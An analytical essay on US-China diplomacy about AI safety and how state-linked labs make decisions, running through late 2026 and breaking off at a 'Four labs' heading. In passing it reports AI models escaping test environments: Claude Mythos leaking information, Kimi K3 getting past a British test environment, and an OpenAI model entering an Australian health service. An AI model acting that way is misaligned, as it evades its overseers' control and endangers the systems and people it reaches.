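# Engaging State-Linked AI Labs on Shared Safety Measures Between Hostile States

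## The parties, the shared danger and the state of official contact

An AI laboratory is state-linked when a government wholly or partly owns, funds or directs it, or can compel it to act. By that measure, every large AI developer in the United States and China has some link to its state, because its government has legal power over it. The two governments are hostile in the sense that each arms against the other and neither trusts the other's account of its intentions. Engagement between such states on AI safety means getting a developer in the other state to adopt measures against a danger that both states face. Governments, laboratories and independent groups of scientists can all attempt this.

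If a laboratory in Shenzhen lost control of a system under test and the system broke into the network of a hospital in Ohio, no American regulator would have authority over the laboratory. The American government could ask what went wrong and whether it would happen again, but it would have reason to doubt any assurance that the laboratory's procedures were now excellent, because a hostile government could have ordered the company to give it. The Chinese government would have the same problem with a laboratory in San Francisco. A milder accident crossed a border between allies in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal company exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

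### The terms

AI laboratories vary in how closely they are tied to the state. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government backing, has close ties. The leading American companies have looser ones. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described everything they had done with the government on safety as voluntary.

A shared hazard is a danger from AI that would harm both rivals whichever side's system caused it. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, gives the example of software vulnerabilities. Frontier models, which are among the most generally capable of their time, have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Singer expects Chinese models to match them soon. A criminal group with such a model could attack banks in either country, wherever the model came from. A Chinese system that improved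 the aim of Chinese missiles would endanger Americans but would not be a shared hazard, and Beijing would have no reason to discuss it.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, divides possible incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. Incidents of the first kind are shared hazards almost by definition. An attack is a shared hazard only when the attacker is a third party that neither government wants armed, which is why American officials so often mention "non-state actors" when they give their reasons for talking to Beijing.

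Rival states discuss such things at three levels of formality. In official talks, which diplomats call Track 1, representatives act for their governments, as at the Geneva meeting of May 2024, described below. In semi-official talks (Track 1.5), officials take part in a private capacity alongside people from outside government, as a serving arms-control diplomat might at an academic workshop. Unofficial dialogue (Track 2) brings together scientists, former officials and other private citizens. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, convenes such dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts.

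A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or a visit, that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without restricting either side's forces or products. One example would be an agreement between two governments to warn each other when an AI system has escaped control.

### The security dilemma

Even a step as small as that runs into the security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950. A government that fears attack takes measures to protect itself. Its rival sees the measures but cannot tell that fear is the motive, so it has to plan for the possibility that they are preparations for an attack. The rival arms in turn, the first government takes this as confirmation of its fear, and both end up less secure, although neither wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst where the same equipment serves defence and offence, because a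 government then cannot infer its rival's motives from what the rival builds.

AI comes close to the worst case. Singer would like the two countries to share what they have learned about red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it before release. But he would have each side withhold the prompts it uses to make models disclose sensitive data, and any specialist knowledge it has fed into models in fields like biology. The prompts are sensitive because a list that helps a developer test a model's safeguards would also help anyone else get past them.

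The same ambiguity attaches to the race itself. Bessent argued on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He may well mean it as a defensive argument. What a planner in Beijing takes from it is that the United States intends to stay ahead and regards its private laboratories as part of the national defence, and President Trump's remark the same day that "whoever wins SI wins" will not have reassured him. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

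A request for talks can also look like a manoeuvre. Asia Times (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, as Washington and Beijing planned a dialogue on AI, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted that tighter controls on Chinese AI development would follow. This reading is understandable from the trailing side. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, observes that America leads but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up. A country in that position will scrutinise any proposal that might keep it behind.

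The concept applies only to rivals who would both settle for safety if each could be sure of the other. If one of them wants dominance for its own sake, reassurance will not remove the conflict, and that government has good reason to claim that it wants only safety.

### From San Francisco to Beijing, 2023 to May 2026

Official contact on AI began in November 2023, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss the technology. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules.

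The choice of delegates partly explains this. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an account of the whole sequence in the newsletter Geopolitechs. The Foreign Ministry department that handles North America led for China, supported by the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Singer says more bluntly that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The American side also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. In separate, polite summaries, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive."

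The two sides also differed over where any rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations at the centre. The American negotiators avoided the words "rules" and "standards" and preferred to speak of building a global consensus. Geopolitechs is inclined to count it as progress that the two sides met calmly at all, while Singer calls the meeting a failure, but both agree that it produced no output.

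Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The White House announced that both sides affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs considers this the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. The commitment is narrow, because it covers a single decision that neither government had shown any wish to hand to a machine, and it includes no means of verification. Its value is in showing that the two governments could agree on a sentence about military AI and publish it.

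After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the American government showed little interest in resuming the talks, and most dealings over AI concerned chips. Interest revived in the spring of 2026 with a new generation of models that were good at finding security flaws, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos. During Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the models away from non-state actors. Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to put them on while competing.

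China formally announced the dialogue on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese government published his statement through Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not announced a dialogue by then. For some months, the only public evidence of it was the Chinese statement and two American television interviews.

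### What the two governments wrote in September

The next known discussion came on Sunday 20 September in New York, four days before Xi's formal talks with Trump in Washington. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for consultations on trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that they "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", but gives no further detail about those dialogues. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that Bessent focused that weekend on creating a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

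In Geneva in 2024, security officials had faced diplomats. Now the officials who ran the trade relationship on both sides had taken over AI as well. This removes one source of the earlier mismatch, since both delegations presumably answered to people with the authority to settle things. It also means that the AI talks depend on the trade talks staying civil.

Washington published its account of the summit late on Friday 25 September, in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) followed on the 26th. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording on AI, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese points. Set side by side, with what Bessent said elsewhere, they come to this:

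| Point | Washington's text | Beijing's text | Officials' remarks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Established, to exchange views on risks and benefits | Same purpose | |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November | |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one | Bessent: for prompt notice of serious incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" | |
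| Exchange on testing models before release | Absent | Absent | Bessent expected it |

The overlap is real, and it matters that both governments put it in writing, but it is limited. Neither text gives the dialogue an agenda beyond "risks and benefits" or places any duty on a laboratory. Berkowitz noted at once that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, since it could not pass on warnings it had not received.

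Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded that it respected the American side's wording but kept using its own, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Because the two governments have not given the same public account of what they decided to call the subject, either one's claims about what they agreed in private deserve some caution. The governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though that work is separate from the AI channel.

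In the weeks that followed, each side described the dialogue in terms of its own priorities. On 28 September, Guo called it an "important pathway" for governing AI and asked for a central role for the UN, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors on 23 October that AI had to remain under human control and that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent's priorities were more technical. In September he had spoken of protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and of keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected to exchange best practices for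 testing advanced models before their release, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the agreement contained none of this. China still seems more interested in world rules and the US in particular dangers, as in Geneva, even though the delegates have changed.

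### Shenzhen and what followed

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The meeting lasted about an hour, and Trump raised trade, farm sales, Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in his opening remarks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The tone was very warm. Three days earlier the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

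The only account of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving the technology, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not describe a rule about military decisions in those remarks. Wang Yi's October statement on human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it was about AI development in general and came a month before the meeting, so it cannot confirm what Xi said there.

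Bessent's report may still be true. He travelled with Trump, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on relations with China. But Trump and Xi put another military matter in writing the same day in Shenzhen, and did not do so for AI. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) quotes the joint declaration they issued with Vladimir Putin that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

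Bessent's exact words matter more than usual because there is no written text to correct them. He spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but later in the same interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is narrower and might not cover a drone's choice of target, as the first would. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it could describe an officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who welcomes the understanding, warned VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine advises. The 2024 Lima statement covered far less ground, but it was in writing and used the word "control".

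Both militaries have plans that a precise rule would constrain. Liao says that the People's Liberation Army wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents, and on 30 September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for the American military. These plans may be why the understanding was never put in writing, though nobody involved has said so.

As of the latest reports, from late November, no known public record shows a separate session of the dialogue due by that month, a working incident channel, a person assigned to staff it or a message sent through it. On 17 November, the day before the APEC leaders gathered, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for the session and no threshold for an alert. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that no session took place, since officials can meet without publishing a summary. The governments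 may also count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the November deadline as pointing to that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If so, the exchange consisted of part of an hour between two presidents, with no sign that anyone compared methods of testing a model.

Expectations had been low. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal for November was only to begin a conversation about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do about them at home. The public record does not show whether officials have begun even that conversation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

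## Judging whether a rival has reason to cooperate

A government or laboratory first has to decide whether to propose an agreement at all. It can seek one now, share evidence of the danger and build contacts until one becomes possible, or act alone, for instance by better protecting its own banks and hospitals. An offer made too early can lead the rival to demand concessions in return for safety measures, while waiting too long risks an accident before any agreement is reached. The right choice depends largely on how each side values the possible outcomes, and a simple game-theoretic model shows which of those values matter most.

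### The restraint game

Suppose two rival governments each choose between racing and restraint without knowing the other's choice. Restraint might mean holding back a type of AI system until its developer can show that it is under control. The table gives one government's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other government faces the same table.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
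| Show restraint | 10 | 1 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

Both governments do best when both hold back. A government that races alone gains a lead but risks losing control of its own system, so its payoff is only 8. A government that holds back while its rival races is still exposed to that danger and gains no lead.

Let *p* be the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will show restraint. The expected payoff of restraint is 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. The expected payoff of racing is 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Restraint is at least as good when 1 + 9*p* ≥ 4 + 4*p*, or *p* ≥ 0.6. Below that level, even a government that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race, and racing is rational given its doubts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together and are tempted by a passing hare. Building trust is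 worthwhile here because raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 makes restraint the rational choice.

If the lone racer's payoff rises from 8 to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 8*p*. Restraint matches that only if *p* ≥ 3, and no probability exceeds 1, so no level of trust is enough. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and assurances and visits can't solve it because they work by raising *p*. If the two governments expected to play the same game every year for decades, fear of later retaliation could still keep both restrained, as Robert Axelrod argued in the 1980s. But that fear won't restrain a government that thinks one victory will end the contest permanently, which is roughly what Trump's "whoever wins SI wins" implies.

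Whether a government prefers mutual restraint to racing alone depends mostly on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, while winning alone is worth 12 if all goes well and nothing if the winner loses control of its system. A government that puts the chance of losing control at one in three values racing alone at 8, so it prefers restraint. At one in six, both options are worth 10. A government that thinks the risk is lower than that will race even if it fully trusts its rival to hold back. If a diplomat persuades such a government that its rival will hold back, the government learns only that it can race unopposed, so it has to be convinced of the danger first.

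Both governments have to hold the belief. If Washington values the lone race at 8 and Beijing values it at 12, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, and Washington should set *p* at zero. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion from diplomatic experience. Karson and Koh worry that China will demand concessions in exchange for joining a warning channel. Their best safeguard is "roughly symmetric risk perception", because a government that wants the channel for its own sake has no reason to make joining conditional on concessions.

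Some researchers inside laboratories reason the same way. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that AI would probably match his own programming within a year (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He kept working on it because he reasoned that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still advance and end his career, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu believes AI will cause harm, at least to people like himself, but he doesn't expect others to stop. A credible agreement could in principle solve this problem of trust.

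The game also suggests why rivals might start with small measures. If a measure is limited enough that being cheated does less harm, so that the payoff for restraint against a racer is 3 instead of 1, the threshold in the original game falls from 0.6 to about 0.33.

### Ripe moments

Payoffs change over time, and the political scientist I. William Zartman has argued since the 1980s that timing decides whether enemies negotiate. In his theory, a conflict is ripe for negotiation when both parties see a painful stalemate and a way out. In a painful stalemate, neither side can win by escalating and the deadlock hurts both. A way out is a sense that a negotiated solution exists and that the opponent is also looking for it. In terms of the game, a stalemate lowers what each side expects to gain from continuing to race, and a way out raises its estimate that the other will stop too.

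One of Zartman's examples is the war in Angola. By 1988 South African troops had fought Cuban and Angolan forces to a damaging deadlock, and American mediators had a plan that tied the Cubans' departure to Namibia's independence. The parties signed an agreement that December.

Critics object that people call a moment ripe only after talks succeed, and unripe only after they fail, so the theory fits any outcome and can't predict one. Zartman replies that analysts can find evidence of the two perceptions before talks begin, in what leaders tell their own officials and in the losses they are suffering from the conflict. He also treats ripeness as necessary for success but not sufficient, which protects the theory but makes it less useful, since a failed negotiation can no longer count against it. The first reply is better because it gives an analyst something to look for. It also carries a risk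 for policy, because a government that would rather not negotiate can always say that the time is not ripe.

### Smallpox

Hostile powers cooperated successfully to eradicate smallpox, but the case only partly fits the theory. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a global campaign to eradicate the disease to the World Health Assembly. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which remained usable in tropical heat. The United States supplied money and equipment, and its Communicable Disease Center ran campaigns in some twenty countries in West and Central Africa. D. A. Henderson, an American from that agency, led the World Health Organization's programme from 1966. According to Henderson, the organisation's director-general expected the programme to fail and wanted an American to take the blame. The last natural case occurred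 in Somalia in 1977.

The two superpowers cooperated to eradicate smallpox even though neither was in a painful stalemate. Each had eliminated the disease at home before the campaign began, but still had to pay to vaccinate its citizens and feared imported cases. The way out was unusually good because smallpox had no animal host, a cheap vaccine stopped it, and the rash was so distinctive that a villager could identify it from a picture card. With such a good remedy, a modest interest was enough for the two governments to cooperate, though others in far more painful stalemates have failed to do so.

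The hazard was also easy to separate from the rivalry. Nobody had built the virus to gain an advantage, and vaccinating children in India did not affect the military balance. Most of the work took place in third countries, so neither superpower had to open a sensitive site to the other or trust the other's account of the results.

Even so, the separation was incomplete. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who left for the United States in 1992, described how the programme produced smallpox as a weapon while Soviet vaccine was helping to eradicate the disease. Cooperation against a shared hazard is poor evidence of a rival's intentions elsewhere. Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating.

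The comparison with smallpox eradication fails at its most important point, because the danger from AI comes from the same laboratories and models in which the two countries are competing. A measure that limits the danger may therefore also limit a competitor. Smallpox was also killing perhaps two million people a year in 1967, whereas the worst harms from AI are still forecasts. AI has no equivalent of a vaccine, or of a last case after which everyone can stop.

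Some AI hazards are more like smallpox than others. One contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, suggests that the two governments might first agree to screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist helped by an AI model could not obtain the material for a weapon. Such screening would not make either country's models stronger or weaker.

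### Mythos in Washington

Zartman thought that a recent near-disaster could partly substitute for a stalemate, and the obvious candidate for such an event in AI is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model had found and repaired a 16-year-old flaw in the media library FFmpeg, and it had escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave a limited version to a group of companies for defensive work.

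The American government's action plan of July 2025 described a race for "global dominance" and promised to dismantle regulation that slowed American firms (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Within a month of the announcement, officials were discussing government review of models before release, a reversal that Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) attributes to concern over Mythos. Bessent complained privately that the work was going too slowly, according to *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026). On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and developers may submit those models for review before release.

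Mythos was probably not the only cause of the policy. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source who said the policy was in the works before the model appeared. Klare also points to other reports of models circumventing their guardrails and to a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use.

It is also unclear how much Washington's view moved. Trump had postponed the order in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned him that voluntary vetting would turn into de facto licensing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) explains that Sacks sees the contest with China as potentially existential, which is the belief that the payoff of 12 represents. The final text, reproduced in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*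 (2026), opens with a refusal to "stifle" innovation through burdensome regulation. Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* points out that the order expressly creates no licensing power. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treats the order as proof that those who want the fastest possible development still prevail.

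Trump's own remarks support this. In late July he said that the government had to "be careful in both ways" and must not restrict companies so much that America came second to China. In September he called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy". Washington seems to have concluded from Mythos that powerful models can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but there is much less sign that Mythos lowered the value it places on winning.

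### Mythos in Beijing

Chinese officials had written about loss of AI control well before Mythos. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, stated in a September 2024 framework that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later, it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* gives this history, citing Reuters. China's 2025 national emergency plan placed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as Karson and Koh note.

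Anthropic's Mythos model made the danger concrete and tied it to the United States. In May a leading Chinese foreign-policy institute cited the model in an essay arguing that general-purpose AI had become a global problem, according to a summary in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chinese officials asked for access to the model and did not get it. By August, people familiar with the matter said the Chinese government feared Mythos as an offensive weapon against China and wanted to know why Anthropic would not let Chinese users have it for ordinary purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

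People who feared the capability also wanted it. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that winners and losers would depend on who took the lead in building new "offensive and defensive systems" with AI agents. A ChinaFile contributor finds the same mixture more widely, with worry about China's defences alongside new urgency about building comparable offensive tools. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping that a frightening demonstration will produce cooperation. Mythos was evidence of the hazard, which should lower the payoff from racing alone. But it also showed how much a racer could win, which raises that payoff, so the net effect could go either way.

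### Different fears

The fullest public statement of what Beijing fears came on 13 September, when Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, listed six AI risks in an article for the internet regulator's magazine. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first was to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", from hostile forces who use AI to spread rumours cheaply. Chen also warned of attacks on critical infrastructure, naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, though he did not claim that anyone had used either against China. He also listed American technology controls. Beijing therefore counts some American policy as an AI risk, and an American negotiator can hardly offer to cooperate against that policy.

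The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* concludes that Chen sees the dangers mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and strategic rivalry. This is unsurprising for a security minister, and other parts of the state have other concerns. The day after his article appeared, the internet regulator issued a new version of its framework that names loss of control as a core risk, although the framework is non-binding guidance.

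US officials publicly express a narrower set of worries, about non-state actors and keeping the American lead. Few would regard political rumours about the Communist Party as a safety problem.

The two sides still agree on some things. In November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua's account. Nine days earlier, Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in the speech that The Straits Times reported. Both sides face the risk of losing that control. Mythos got out of its test environment, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as Realtid also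 reports. But such statements are easy to make, and neither leader has said what he would give up to act on them.

### The case against talking

Some American critics think that talks can serve only the side that is behind, because the leader has more to lose from a pause and more to reveal in any exchange. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) are open to cooperation in some fields, but *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* lists as one risk that joint safety work may improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. Critics can also point to September, when three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and the technique common, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits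 back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the charge is true, it is reasonable to doubt that the same companies would use shared safety methods only for safety.

Critics cited by ChinaFile say that China has long hidden its intentions in military and arms control talks, and that it will use AI talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. The 2024 Geneva meeting largely fit that prediction, with Chinese officials objecting to US restrictions on AI.

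These arguments are strong against a joint slowdown, or joint research that could make models more capable. They are weaker against an exchange of warnings about accidents, which gives away very little. Countries in the lead have also sometimes gained by sharing. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States. The critics also assume that the lead will last. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official whom Klare quotes, thinks that China may be closer to a model like Mythos than many in Washington hope. If he is right, the United States will soon have a direct interest in how well a Chinese laboratory guards such a model.

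Beijing has the opposite suspicion, that talks serve the side that is ahead. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for cooperation with China on the pace of AI, he also called for continued restrictions on selling it advanced chips. The state-run Global Times described his essay as a "Cold War playbook". Speaking to WYSO, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked more calmly what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while it limits China's computing power. Nobody has given a good answer for a general slowdown, but the question is easier to answer for narrower measures, such as warning the other side about an escaped AI system, which requires no chips.

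Sceptics in each capital believe that a deal would favour the other side, but at most one group can be right about any given deal.

### Signs to watch

A government's beliefs have to be inferred from its actions, and the most informative are the rules it imposes on its own developers without asking its rival for anything in return. China requires public AI services to pass a security review and register before launch. This is a real burden, but the reviews also serve censorship, which makes them weaker evidence that China fears accidents. The American review is voluntary, and Trump hesitated even over that.

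A government's concern about its own country's models is better evidence that it believes in a shared hazard than its concern about a rival's. Chen named two American models and Bessent has warned of Chinese ones, but ordinary rivalry could explain both warnings equally well. The Business Times reported in August that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of the companies' own models. A social-media account close to China's state broadcaster had also proposed tying access to future models to how dangerous they are. An American official could give China the same kind of evidence by publicly describing an American model as a danger to Americans and accepting some commercial loss as a result.

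Disputes over other issues test whether a rival will deal with a shared hazard separately. Xi made his remarks about human control three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, while his ministries were protesting the new rules, which is mildly encouraging. If Beijing held up the incident channel until the rules changed, it would show that it values the channel mainly as leverage. Spending is also informative, especially after an alarming incident. A government that responds by funding only its own version of the dangerous tool sees the tool's advantages more clearly than its dangers.

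On the evidence up to late November 2026, whether a rival has reason to cooperate depends on the hazard. It is worth trying directly for agreement on misuse by terrorists or criminals and on warnings about accidents, since both governments have reason to fear the harm and neither would have to give up a lead. A mutual slowdown is out of reach while each government talks as though winning alone were the best outcome, and until that changes each will have to rely on its own precautions. Loss of control is an intermediate case. Officials on both sides now mention the risk, but neither government has shown that it would hold back a valuable system of its own because of it. For now, the useful work is to prepare by comparing evidence and agreeing on what an escape would look like.

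## Finding out who can decide for a state-linked lab

Comparing evidence requires a partner who is free to share it, and the person who answers a lab's email may not be. Who can decide largely depends on the measure, so it is best to start with a particular measure and ask who could order it and who could stop it. If an American group wants DeepSeek to test whether its next model tries to copy itself, the founder can probably order the test on his own. If the group wants a copy of the unpublished model to run the test itself, he will probably have to register the transfer with the Ministry of Commerce. If it wants DeepSeek to report accidents to Washington, nobody at the company could safely agree without asking the Chinese government.

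Few labs are worth this effort. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), and most are presumably too weak to endanger anyone abroad.

### Mapping a lab

Company registries show who owns a lab, and a founder with most of the votes can usually decide testing and release dates himself. The size of a state shareholding is a poor guide to the state's influence. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, state bodies acquired seats on some technology companies' boards during the crackdown of 2020 to 2022. ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary gave up a board seat with a stake of only 1 per cent. A state-appointed director may not be able to order a safety test, but he will probably hear of any agreement with foreigners.

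Investors have the most power over a lab just before it needs more money. Chinese officials have discussed restricting the funding of AI start-ups, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). Suppliers of computing power can have similar power over a lab. MERICS's *China's AI development model* describes a national network for pooling computing capacity, in which a laboratory owned by a provincial government plays a leading part. A developer that trains on such a network, rather than in its own data centre, may need an official's consent for a safety test that occupies thousands of chips for a month.

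Regulators often know a lot about a model already. For the security review before launch, a Chinese developer has to document where its training data came from, test the model against 31 listed risks and file a plan for handling forbidden output, according to an analysis in Lawfare. The tests mostly cover content, but the Cyberspace Administration could add one for loss of control to the same filing, which every developer would then have to run. Rules of April 2026 also require companies and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. It is unclear whether these committees can stop a project that management wants.

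A lab with a military contract has a customer who can classify its test results. A Chinese lab without one may still have military ties, because the armed forces run "rapid response groups" that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the agencies on both sides, says open sources suggest that these groups still operate despite recent purges.

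The law limits what even a willing lab can give. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist intelligence work. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI and told companies that, with immediate effect, they must register before selling or licensing the listed technologies abroad. Moving abroad does not free a company from Beijing's control. Manus, a Chinese start-up, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Beijing had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the new rules as writing that precedent into export law.

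The personal views of a lab's leaders matter most when they also own the lab. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm", first with cyber and soon with biological abilities. He seems likely to listen to a proposal about either. But he is an employee, so Tencent's management would still have to agree.

### Four labs

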